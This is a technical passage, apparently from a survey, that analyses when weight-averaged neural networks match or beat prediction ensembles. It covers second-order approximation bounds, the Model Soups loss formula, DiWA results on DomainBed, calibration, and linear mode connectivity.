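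The inequality holds because the covariance can't exceed the variance. In the earlier numerical example, with a variance of 0.09, a covariance of 0.03 and twenty members, the first term on the right is −0.057. If the locality term stays below 0.057, the averaged model therefore has a lower expected error than a typical member, though not necessarily a lower error than the best of the twenty.

Moving the members closer together shrinks the benefit of averaging and the error of the approximation at the same rate, so Lemma 3 doesn't guarantee that averaging helps once the members are close enough. The benefit depends on $\text{var}-\text{cov}$, which is half the expected squared difference between two members' predictions. That difference is first order in the deviations, so its square is second order, just like the locality term.

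The two-weight network provides a counterexample. Take the members (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), and suppose the correct output is 0.9. Each member outputs 0.96, for a squared error of 0.0036, while the averaged model outputs 1, for a squared error of 0.01. With deviations half as large, each member's squared error is 0.0081, still lower than the averaged model's, and the same is true for any smaller deviations. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly the members disagree, how the output curves and the ensemble's error on that input.

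### Checkpoints from a single run

The three-term formula assumes identically distributed learning procedures, as in DiWA's separate runs. But SWA and SWAD average checkpoints from one run, and a checkpoint at step 1,000 doesn't have the same distribution as one at step 5,000.

Ramé and colleagues deal with this by numbering the checkpoints from 1 to $M$ at random instead of from earliest to latest. Each member is then equally likely to be any of the checkpoints, so the members are identically distributed. The average of the weights doesn't depend on their order, so the final model is unchanged.

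The shuffle makes the formula valid, but it also changes what the terms mean. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a run has two checkpoints that always predict 0.6 and 1.0, so neither prediction varies across runs. After shuffling, each member predicts 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half, so its average prediction is 0.8 and its variance is 0.04. This variance comes entirely from the difference between early and late checkpoints. When one member predicts 0.6, the other predicts 1.0, so their covariance is −0.04. The formula gives $0.04+0.02-0.02=0.04$, which is the correct squared error for an ensemble that predicts 0.8.

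The shuffle removes the objection that the members have different distributions, but doesn't make them independent. The covariance between checkpoints from one run is usually high because they share hyperparameters, data order and augmentations.

### ReLU units

The proof of Lemma 1 needs continuous second derivatives. Smooth activation functions such as GELU, common in transformers, provide them. Izmailov et al. and Ramé et al. trained ResNets with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink at zero.

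A one-weight example shows the lemma failing at the kink. Let the network be $f=\max(x+w,0)$, with one member at $w=0.1$ and the other at $w=-0.1$. At $x=0$ the members output 0.1 and 0, so the ensemble outputs 0.05, while the averaged model has $w=0$ and outputs 0. Halving the deviations halves this difference to 0.025, but under the lemma it should fall to a quarter of its original size.

But the two outputs differ only when $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean difference is 0.0025. Halving the deviations reduces it to a quarter of that, 0.000625, because the difference at the kink and the share of inputs near the kink both halve. Proposition 1 concerns the mean over inputs, so it can still hold with ReLU units if the inputs aren't concentrated at the kinks. Away from the kinks, the output of a plain ReLU network is a polynomial in the weights,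 and its curvature comes from products of weights in different layers, as in $f=abx$.

Batch normalization layers raise a more practical problem. They store the mean and spread of the activations seen during training, but the averaged network has no such statistics of its own. Izmailov and colleagues compute them with one extra pass over the data after averaging.

### Attempts to bound the remainder

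*On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) still describes it as unclear why linear averaging of weights works so well as a way of ensembling. Lemma 1 supplies a mechanism, but its force depends on the size of the remainder. If the output's curvature is nowhere larger than $K$ in absolute value between the members and their average, then

$$|f_{\text{ENS}}-f_{\text{WA}}|\le\tfrac12 K\Delta^2.$$

In the two-weight network, $K=1$. The members (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) give $\Delta^2=0.08$, so they reach the bound exactly. For a real network, $K$ is hard to find.

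*Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (2025) derives a polynomial bound on the remainder of a network's first-order expansion, for weights within a given size. *Model Merging* (2026) bounds the second derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the weights. This second bound includes a product of the sizes of successive weight matrices and a part that depends on the second derivative of the activation function. Such products grow quickly with depth. If every layer contributed a factor of two, ten layers would give a factor of more than a thousand. These bounds can show that the constant is finite, but they are probably far too loose to show that the ensemble and the averaged model agree closely.

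*Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) comes close to the setting of Lemma 1. It considers a mixture of a base model and one fine-tuned version, shows that the first-order terms cancel, and bounds the error through the Hessian of the output. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) and *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) instead expand the loss around a fine-tuned model's weights. They bound how much worse the merged model can be than that fine-tuned model on the task it was fine-tuned for, which is different from bounding the merged model's distance to an ensemble.

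*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) gives an exact formula for how two updates interact. If $u$ and $v$ are updates to a shared checkpoint $\theta_0$ and $L$ is a smooth loss, the change in loss from applying both equals the sum of the two separate changes plus

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 u^{\top}\nabla^2L(\theta_0+su+rv)\,v\;dr\,ds.$$

The formula also shows that updates at right angles to each other in weight space can still interact. The same happens in the two-weight network, where changing $a$ by $u$ and changing $b$ by $v$ are perpendicular moves from $(1, 1)$, but making both changes gives an output of $1+u+v+uv$, which includes a $uv$ term that neither change produces alone.

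### How close are the two in practice?

On CIFAR-100, Izmailov and colleagues collected checkpoints from a ResNet-164 over 20 epochs with a cyclical learning rate, then compared the averaged network's class probabilities with the ensemble's. The mean distance between them was 0.079, compared with 0.126 between consecutive checkpoints. The averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.26% of the images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.33%.

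These figures support the approximation, but 0.079 isn't a small fraction of 0.126. An ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, so its members are closer to it than to each other. If the checkpoints' predictions varied independently around a common mean, each would be roughly 0.09 from a large ensemble. By this rough standard, the averaged network's probabilities were only slightly closer to the ensemble's than a typical checkpoint's were. The higher label agreement is better evidence that the averaged network behaved like the ensemble.

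Most later tests compare the accuracy of averaged models and ensembles. Ramé and colleagues combined two to nine models trained on three domains of OfficeHome, a DomainBed dataset of everyday objects, and tested them on the fourth domain, artworks. The averaged models' accuracy closely tracked the ensembles' and was slightly but consistently higher. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) also found that averaging two fine-tuned models gave accuracy close to that of their ensemble. Accuracy is a weak test of Lemma 1, though, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. The averaged models' consistent advantage on OfficeHome also means that the remainder was large enough to affect accuracy.

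*SyMerge* (2024) tested the internal representations of ViT-B/32, an image model. It paired a model fine-tuned on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, with models fine-tuned on seven other tasks. For each pair, it compared the representation from the interpolated weights with the interpolation of the two models' representations. The cosine similarity was high for every pair, even halfway between the models. However, cosine similarity ignores differences in length, and models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network may already have similar representations. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between the two original models' representations.

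This property is called cross-task linearity. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) extends it from pairs to larger sets of models, but only by assuming that it is transitive, meaning that if it holds between models A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Approximations aren't generally transitive, because their errors can add up. Lemma 1 doesn't need this assumption because it expands all the members around the same point.

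Another check is to compare the models' decisions. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned a small multiple-choice model four times with different random seeds. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions, and the weight average of a pair differed from each member on 5.2%, which adds up to 10.4% across the two members. When both members choose the same option, an ensemble that averages their logits must choose it too. If the weight average had also matched at least one member on every decision, the total would have been 9.5%. Each decision where it differs from two members that agree counts twice toward the 0.9-point excess, so this can have happened on at most about 0.5% of decisions, as expected if the outputs were almost linear between the seeds.

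The match was much worse for specialists, each fine-tuned with one extra kind of training data. Khan and colleagues measured how much of the specialists' improvement over ordinary fine-tuning each combination kept. The weight average of four specialists kept 52%. Six prediction ensembles (three ways of combining predictions, each with and without the ordinary model) kept between 26% and 54%. The only rule that matched the weight average was to pick the most confident member, which isn't averaging. For members very close together, averaging logits, probabilities or weights should give nearly the same answer, since the first-order terms cancel in each case. These specialists were apparently too far apart for this to hold.

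At still larger distances, the averaged model can fail completely. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) averaged the weights of an ensemble's members, and the result did worse than a single network. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random on downstream benchmarks, whereas averages of models from continued pretraining slightly outperformed the ensembles.

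## When does the averaged model do better or worse than the ensemble?

The expansion of the output shows that an averaged model and an ensemble of nearby members give almost the same predictions, but it doesn't show which has the lower error. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation that gives the sign and size of the difference. It applies to cross-entropy loss and a two-member ensemble that averages logits.

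### A formula for the difference in loss

Let $\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2$ be the averaged weights, where $\alpha$ is the share of the second member. The ensemble mixes the two members' logits in the same proportions. Both models multiply their logits by a positive constant $\beta$ before converting them into probabilities, and a larger $\beta$ makes the predictions more confident. The approximation is

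$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WA}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ENS}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\Big(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{WA}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p_\alpha(x)}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected cross-entropy, $\Delta f=f(\theta_2)-f(\theta_1)$ is the difference between the members' logits, and $p_\alpha(x)$ contains the averaged model's predicted probabilities. A negative result means that the averaged model has the lower loss.

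The first term in the brackets is the curvature of the loss along the line between the members. If the loss curves upward there, its second derivative is positive, and because of the minus sign the term favors the averaged model.

The second part is the variance, across classes, of the difference between the two members' logits, with each class weighted by the averaged model's probability for it. A variance can't be negative, so this part can only help the ensemble. It is small when the members are similar, and also when the averaged model is confident, because then nearly all the weight is on one class. For example, suppose there are two classes, and the first class's logit minus the second's is 2 higher in one member than in the other. The variance is 1 if the averaged model gives each class a probability of 0.5, but only 0.19 if it gives one class 0.95.

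The derivation starts from an exact expression for the difference in logits. With $\delta=\theta_2-\theta_1$,

$$f_{\text{ENS}}-f_{\text{WA}}=\int_0^1\min\{(1-\alpha)\tau,\ \alpha(1-\tau)\}\;\delta^{\top}\nabla^2f(\theta_\tau)\,\delta\;d\tau.$$

If the logits are roughly quadratic along the line, their curvature $\kappa=\delta^{\top}\nabla^2f\,\delta$ is roughly constant and can come out of the integral. The rest integrates to $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$, which is the familiar factor of 1/8 for an equal average. Multiplying by the gradient of the cross-entropy then turns the difference in logits into a difference in loss. That gradient is $p_\alpha-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Setting $\beta=1$ for simplicity,

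$$\ell_{\text{WA}}-\ell_{\text{ENS}}\approx-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,(p_\alpha-e_y)^{\top}\kappa.$$

The chain rule links this to the curvature of the loss:

$$\frac{d^2\ell_{\text{WA}}}{d\alpha^2}=\operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p_\alpha}\big[(\delta^{\top}\nabla f)_Y\big]+(p_\alpha-e_y)^{\top}\kappa.$$

Solving for the last term, replacing $\delta^{\top}\nabla f$ with the actual logit difference $\Delta f$ and averaging over the data gives the formula.

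The chain rule also shows that the two parts overlap, because the curvature of the loss already includes the variance. If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, the loss would still curve upwards wherever the members disagreed, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits. But the two parts would cancel, and the averaged model and the ensemble would be identical. The averaged model therefore does better than the ensemble only when the loss curves upwards by more than the members' disagreement accounts for. This happens when the correct class's logit curves downwards relative to the others, so that its lead is higher between the members than linear interpolation would give.

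The network with two weights illustrates both points. Its output $ab$ is the logit of class A, and the logit of class B is always zero. The table gives the parts of the formula for an equal average, in thousandths of a unit of loss.

| Members' weights $(a,b)$ | Correct class | Curvature part | Variance part | Predicted difference | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) | A | −10.76 | 0 | −10.76 | −10.92 |
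| (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) | B | +29.24 | 0 | +29.24 | +29.08 |
| (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9) | A | −3.47 | +8.85 | +5.38 | +5.34 |

With weights (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the averaged model has a logit of 1 for class A, and the ensemble has a logit of 0.96. The extra confidence lowers the averaged model's loss if A is correct and raises it if B is correct. With weights (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9), the loss forms a valley between the members, but the ensemble still has a lower loss than the averaged model.

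### How well the formula predicts real differences

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 models. The fine-tuned models were trained with learning rates of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$, with or without strong data augmentation, and some pairs combined a fine-tuned model with its starting point. For each pair, they tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and compared the averaged model with the ensemble on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. The shifted sets include ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

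For pairs that did not involve a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences in both loss and error, and usually had the right sign. The formula was unreliable at $10^{-4}$. Those models had moved far from their starting point, so there was little reason to expect the logits to be nearly quadratic between them.

The results also depended on $\beta$, which Wortsman and colleagues chose separately for each pair, $\alpha$ and test set to minimize the averaged model's cross-entropy. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 gave much poorer predictions of the difference in error. Choosing $\beta$ this way and measuring the curvature of the loss both require labels from the test distribution, so a developer can't use the formula to predict which method will do better on unfamiliar data. A developer who had those labels could test both methods directly, so the formula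 is more useful for explaining a difference after measuring it.

### Results on ImageNet and its shifted versions

The contrast between familiar and shifted data is clearest in the sweep of 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 models. The table's last column gives mean accuracy over the same five shifted test sets.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
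| Uniform average | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy average | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The uniform average and the ensemble contain the same 72 members, so the difference between their errors is the ensemble gap. The average's error is 1.22 percentage points higher than the ensemble's on ImageNet and 0.68 points lower on the shifted sets. The greedy versions are harder to compare because a model that improves an average doesn't necessarily improve an ensemble, so the two procedures can keep different members. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images from the Mekong Delta* (2026) has a similar problem. It attributes weight averaging's advantage over an ensemble of all the models to the choice of complementary checkpoints, but the comparison changes both the set of members and the way they are combined.

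The ensemble's lead on ImageNet is probably due in part to bad runs. Among random pairs of models from the same sweep, the ensemble was more accurate than the averaged model when one of the learning rates was high. Better mixing weights can also remove the lead. Wortsman and colleagues used validation data to learn a separate mixture of the models for each layer. The resulting network, which still needed only one forward pass, reached 81.37% on ImageNet and 50.87% on the shifted sets, slightly above the plain ensemble on both.

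The other experiments show the same advantage under shift, but almost no difference on ImageNet. Each entry below gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy on the shifted sets. ViT-G and BASIC-L are much larger pretrained image models.

| Members | Averaged model (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three CLIP models, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 80.08 / 49.75 | 80.17 / 49.36 |
| Three CLIP models, learning rate $3\times10^{-5}$ | 80.24 / 47.97 | 80.19 / 46.33 |
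| ViT-G models, greedy selection | 90.94 / 85.02 | 90.93 / 84.33 |
| BASIC-L models, greedy selection | 90.98 / 86.40 | 91.02 / 86.20 |

The three CLIP models in each group differ only in the strength of their data augmentation, and both methods combine the same three. Tripling the learning rate increased the averaged model's lead over the ensemble under shift from 0.39 to 1.64 points. This is consistent with a second-order difference, since higher learning rates generally leave the members further apart. At still higher learning rates, however, the ensemble is better. For the ViT-G models, the ensemble was significantly worse than the averaged model on all five shifted sets except ImageNetV2, which is the set most like the original because its creators tried to reproduce how ImageNet was collected.

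### Results on OfficeHome, PACS and the rest of DomainBed

Ramé and colleagues found the same pattern in a different setting, where they fine-tuned models from a shared pretrained network with the same initial classifier layer and mild hyperparameter ranges. On the artworks in OfficeHome, the average of 20 models reached 67.3% accuracy and the ensemble 66.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 points. With 60 models, the figures were 67.7% and 66.5%. On the art paintings in PACS, the averaged models did as well as the ensembles or slightly better.

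The first-order argument can't explain such a consistent advantage. Ramé and colleagues refer to the formula from *Model soups* as an initial explanation and leave a full analysis of the second-order difference to future work. The formula suggests that the advantage could come from a loss that curves strongly upwards on the target data, or from an averaged model that makes confident predictions there. It doesn't explain why the loss should curve this way on artworks.

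How much the averaged model and the ensemble differ in loss depends on whether the averaged model is correct as well as how confident it is. If it is confident and correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, so small changes in the logits hardly matter and the two methods have almost the same loss. If it is confident and wrong, the gradient is large, so even a small difference in the logits affects the loss. Shifted data contain more of these confident mistakes, which may be why the methods differ more there. Which method has the lower loss still depends on how the logits curve as the weights change.

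Across the five DomainBed datasets, the result depended on how the classifier layer was initialized. With a shared random classifier and 20 members, the uniformly averaged model had a mean accuracy of 66.8%, against 67.1% for the ensemble. The averaged model was better by 0.4 to 0.8 points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, but worse on TerraIncognita (48.9% against 51.0%) and DomainNet (46.1% against 47.4%). Ramé and colleagues attribute the poor results on the last two to some bad runs. When they trained the classifier on its own before fine-tuning the whole network, which keeps the members' weights closer together, the averaged model was better on four of the five datasets, with a mean of 67.6% against 67.2%.

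These comparisons use the same members for both methods, which favors weight averaging because its members must have weights close enough to average. An ensemble has no such restriction. When Ramé and colleagues gave each of the 60 OfficeHome models a different initial classifier, the ensemble reached 68.5%, while averaging these more distant weights gave only 65.9%. The ensemble also beat the best averaged model, which reached 67.7%. Similarly, *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), a paper on uncertainty estimates, describes weight averaging as often competitive with an ensemble of the same fine-tuned models, but with a smaller gain than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

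### An explanation based on shared features

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) offer what they call the first explanation of why averaged models beat ensembles under distribution shift. They study a simple two-layer model in which the first layer selects image features and the second weighs them as evidence for each class. For a single feature, this model works like the two-weight network. A member that uses the feature has weights (1, 1), and one that ignores it has weights (0, 0).

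If both members use a feature, its strength is 1 in both the ensemble and the averaged model. If only one member uses it, its strength is 1/2 in the ensemble. In the averaged model, both of its weights are 1/2, so its strength is 1/4. A shared feature therefore counts twice as much as an unshared one in the ensemble, but four times as much in the averaged model.

Whether this helps depends on which features the members share. Lin and colleagues distinguish invariant features, such as an animal's shape, from spurious ones, such as the background. On the target data, each spurious feature has a probability $p$ of losing its connection with the label. Suppose each member uses $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, and that $m_v$ and $m_s$ of these are shared. Accuracy on the target then increases with the scores

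$$s_{\text{ENS}}=\frac{2(1-p)n_s+2n_v}{\sqrt{2n_s+2m_s}},\qquad s_{\text{WA}}=\frac{2(1-p)(n_s+m_s)+2(n_v+m_v)}{\sqrt{2n_s+14m_s}}.$$

The numerator is the evidence for the correct class, and the denominator grows with the risk that several spurious features point to the same wrong class. Shared invariant features raise only the averaged model's score. Shared spurious features increase both denominators, but the averaged model's grows much faster.

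With $p=0.9$ and 5 invariant and 20 spurious features per member, each member alone scores 1.57. If the members share all their invariant features and none of the spurious ones, the ensemble scores 2.21 and the averaged model 3.79. If they share half their spurious features and no invariant ones, the ensemble scores 1.81 and the averaged model 1.19, which is worse than a single member. If two members use the same features, the ensemble and the averaged model both score 1.57, the same as each member.

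This can explain the results on real images only if fine-tuned models share more of the useful features than of the misleading ones. That is plausible if the useful features come from the shared pretrained network and each run adds its own shortcuts, but two runs on the same dataset could easily learn the same shortcut. Lin and colleagues report simulations and experiments that support their account. Their theory assumes unlimited training data and nearly perfect accuracy on the source distribution, so it can't explain the ensemble's lead on ImageNet. It also models a shift in which familiar backgrounds appear with the wrong animals, whereas the main difficulty in OfficeHome and PACS is unfamiliar kinds of image.

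### Calibration

An ensemble may also be better calibrated than the averaged model. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of the predictions it makes with 60% confidence are correct. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed. Both methods improved accuracy, but only the ensemble improved calibration.

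This is another sign that the second-order difference matters. If the averaged model's logits were almost identical to the ensemble's, its calibration would be almost identical too. The calibration may differ because the averaged model tends to give its top-scoring class a larger lead than the ensemble does, as with weights (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) in the two-weight network. That would make it more confident than the ensemble whether or not its prediction was right.

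More recent work on calibration mostly examines ensembles rather than averaged weights. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles were better calibrated than their members on shifted data, whichever method the researchers used to correct confidence after training. But in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of forecasts of El Niño and related climate patterns, the individual models were already well calibrated, and averaging their probabilities made the ensemble underconfident. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites an earlier finding of the same problem.

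The highest probability in an average of several predictions can't exceed the average of their highest probabilities, so combining the models tends to lower confidence. It also tends to raise accuracy. Together these effects correct overconfidence, but they make the ensemble underconfident if its members are already well calibrated. The ensemble's advantage in calibration depends partly on its members being overconfident, as fine-tuned models often are on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues found that a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet had an average confidence above 70% on ImageNet-A, where its accuracy was 37%.

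Overconfidence can also reduce the accuracy of a weight average, because a member with larger weights has more influence on the result. In the two-layer model, doubling the weights in both layers of one member quadruples the strength of the features that only it uses. The same happens in an ensemble that averages logits. Lin and colleagues tested a remedy on WiSE-FT, the mixture of the original CLIP model and a fine-tuned version. Training methods that discourage overconfidence raised its mean accuracy on five shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model by a constant before averaging worked almost as well.

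Averaging members whose weights are too far apart can worsen the predicted probabilities more than the choice of class. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, averaging an ensemble's weights increased cross-entropy more markedly than it reduced accuracy.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, is the usual correction for both overconfidence and underconfidence. It works for both an averaged model and an ensemble, and it doesn't change which class has the highest logit in a single network. But the constant is hard to choose without labels from the target distribution. Lin and colleagues found that a temperature chosen on ImageNet data failed to calibrate the fine-tuned CLIP model on the shifted test sets, where the model was more overconfident.

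## What keeps fine-tuned models close enough to average?

Averaging works well for some sets of models, but for others it produces a model that performs no better than chance. This depends largely on whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the models' weights, a property known as linear mode connectivity.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure it by the error barrier between two networks:

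$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{E}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{E}(\theta_2)\big).$$

They evaluated 30 points along the line and treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier.

Their experiment tested how much training two networks need to share. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own data order and augmentations. When the copies split at the random initialization, the error along the line between their weights rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for handwritten digits. This barrier disappeared when the copies shared only the first 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In a control on two CIFAR-10 architectures, each copy got a full training schedule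 after the split and the barriers stayed the same, so they didn't shrink merely because copies that split later had less time to drift apart. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and the loss along the line again fell as the copies split later.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a long training history. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned networks from one set of ImageNet weights on chest X-rays and on several domains of DomainNet. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights.

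The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space. On clip art, two of them were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. But on the X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only slightly further apart than the fine-tuned ones (255 compared with 200) and still had a barrier, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that connectivity depends on the strongest components of the weight matrices, those with the largest singular values. Connected networks agree on these components. Random perturbations applied early in training to disrupt them removed the agreement and raised the loss barrier between the networks. The paper speculates that averaging preserves the shared components and averages out the rest, which does little harm if performance depends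 mostly on the shared ones.

### Closeness, connectivity and agreement with the ensemble

Three properties of the members are related but different: they can be close in weight space, the weights between them can have low loss, and their average can give nearly the same outputs as their ensemble.

If the members' weights are close together and the output doesn't curve too sharply as the weights change, the weight-averaged model agrees with the ensemble, as the locality proof showed. When this agreement holds all along the line between two members' weights, the loss is low there too, because squared error and cross-entropy are convex in the outputs. Mixing two members' outputs therefore can't give a higher loss than the same mixture of their losses.

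The reverse doesn't hold, since low loss between two members doesn't guarantee that their average behaves like their ensemble. Take the two-weight network $f=abx$ at $x=1$, with members $(1+t,\,1-t)$ and $(1-t,\,1+t)$. Each member outputs $1-t^2$, so their ensemble does too, while the averaged model outputs 1. Suppose the correct output is $1-t^2/2$. The members and the averaged model are then all wrong by $t^2/2$, and no point on the line between the members is wrong by more, so the barrier is zero for every $t$. Yet at $t=0.8$ the ensemble outputs 0.36 and the averaged model outputs 1.

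This matters for DiWA because its theorem requires the models' weights to be close, while in practice Ramé and colleagues require only that the models are linearly connected. The theorem also gives no threshold for closeness, so the main support for the approximation in the models they actually use is their comparison with ensembles on OfficeHome.

### What happens when the members are less alike

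Ramé and colleagues recommend starting every run from the same classifier layer and drawing hyperparameters from mild ranges. They used the artworks in OfficeHome to test the effect of omitting each precaution. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier start | Hyperparameters | Average of 20 | Ensemble of 20 | Average of 60 | Ensemble of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
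| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

With 20 members, the ensemble gap goes from −1.2 points to +2.5 with different classifiers and +7.7 with extreme hyperparameters.

Giving each run a different random classifier improved the ensemble by 1.4 points and made the averaged model 2.3 points worse. Averaging a final linear layer is harmless when everything before it stays fixed, but during fine-tuning the rest of the network adapts to the classifier it starts with. In the two-weight network, let $a$ be the strength of a feature and $b$ the classifier's weight on it. If each run adjusts $a$ to suit its own $b$, their deviations from the averages across runs become correlated. The difference between the ensemble and the averaged model is the mean product of these deviations, and the products no longer tend to cancel out.

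The mild ranges allow learning rates of $1$, $3$ or $5\times10^{-5}$ and a fixed batch size of 32. The extreme ranges are DomainBed's original ranges, with learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to about $3\times10^{-4}$ and batch sizes from 8 to about 45. They also allow much stronger weight decay. More than half of the learning rates drawn from the extreme range are higher than any in the mild range.

Extreme hyperparameters lowered the averaged model's accuracy by 10.7 points and the ensemble's by 1.8. Ramé and colleagues attribute the ensemble's drop to worse individual models. The averaged model's larger drop suggests that many of these models could no longer be averaged successfully. Their average was less accurate than a single model selected by validation accuracy under the mild ranges, which scored 62.9%. The average of models with different classifiers was more accurate than that single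 model.

In another experiment, they drew pairs of models from the extreme range and compared them by the difference in their learning rates. The larger the difference, the more often the two models' predictions differed, but when it was too large, the averaged model performed worse than the ensemble. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of this difference from the effect of high learning rates. Two learning rates can differ by $2\times10^{-4}$ only if one of them is above $2\times10^{-4}$, and a rate that high could move a model far from the shared starting point whatever the other model's learning rate.

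Training the classifier alone first keeps the members closer together. A randomly initialized classifier can distort the pretrained features early in fine-tuning, and training it beforehand reduces the correction it needs. The clearest evidence that this helps averaging in particular comes from DomainNet, where the averaged model's accuracy rose from 46.1% to 47.4%, while a single selected model's hardly changed (44.1% to 44.3%) and the ensemble's fell slightly (47.4% to 47.0%). On OfficeHome, the averaged model and the ensemble improved by about the same amount, so better individual models could account for the gain. The averaged model did not improve on PACS or VLCS.

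### How much training noise is too much?

Later tests also show that a high learning rate can ruin an average. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026), every merged ResNet-18 collapsed when the fine-tuning learning rate was 0.01, the highest of the three tested. The paper concludes that a small learning rate is an absolute prerequisite for merging.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 and averaged pairs trained at the same learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.2, averaging improved accuracy by a median of 1.2 points. At 0.01 the improvement was only 0.2 points, although the individual networks were about 75% accurate at both rates. Averaging failed at even larger learning rates. The safe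 range seems to depend on the training setup, and a learning rate that is far too high for fine-tuning can be too low for training from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the amount of noise in training, which they approximate by

$$\tilde S=\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $\mu$ the momentum (how strongly past gradients carry over into each step). Plotted against the learning rate alone, the gains for different batch sizes showed no common trend. Plotted against $\tilde S$, they lined up on one curve that rises to a peak and then falls. The bias-variance-covariance-locality analysis would lead one to expect such a curve if more noise makes the members disagree more and also moves them further apart. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the four terms, however, so this is only a possible reading of their results.

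Changing only one hyperparameter at a time isn't a reliable way to keep fine-tuned models close enough to average. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports mixed results from averaging models that differed in a single hyperparameter. The choice of optimizer may also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a case where different optimizers provably converge to regions separated by a loss barrier. DiWA's ablations don't test the effect of optimizer choice, because all of its DomainBed runs used Adam.

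### The geometry of models that differ only in their seed

*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) examined the simplest case, 50 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet and differing only in random seed. Within each layer, all 50 models had moved almost exactly the same distance $l$ from the pretrained weights, and the angle $\theta$ between any two models' displacements was almost constant.

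These two facts determine the rest of the geometry. Let $w_i$ be the change in one layer of model $i$, so that $w_i\cdot w_j=l^2\cos\theta$ for any two models. Let $\mu$ be their centre, the average of infinitely many such models. Then

$$\|\mu\|^2=l^2\cos\theta,\qquad \|w_i-\mu\|^2=l^2(1-\cos\theta)=r^2,\qquad (w_i-\mu)\cdot(w_j-\mu)=0.$$

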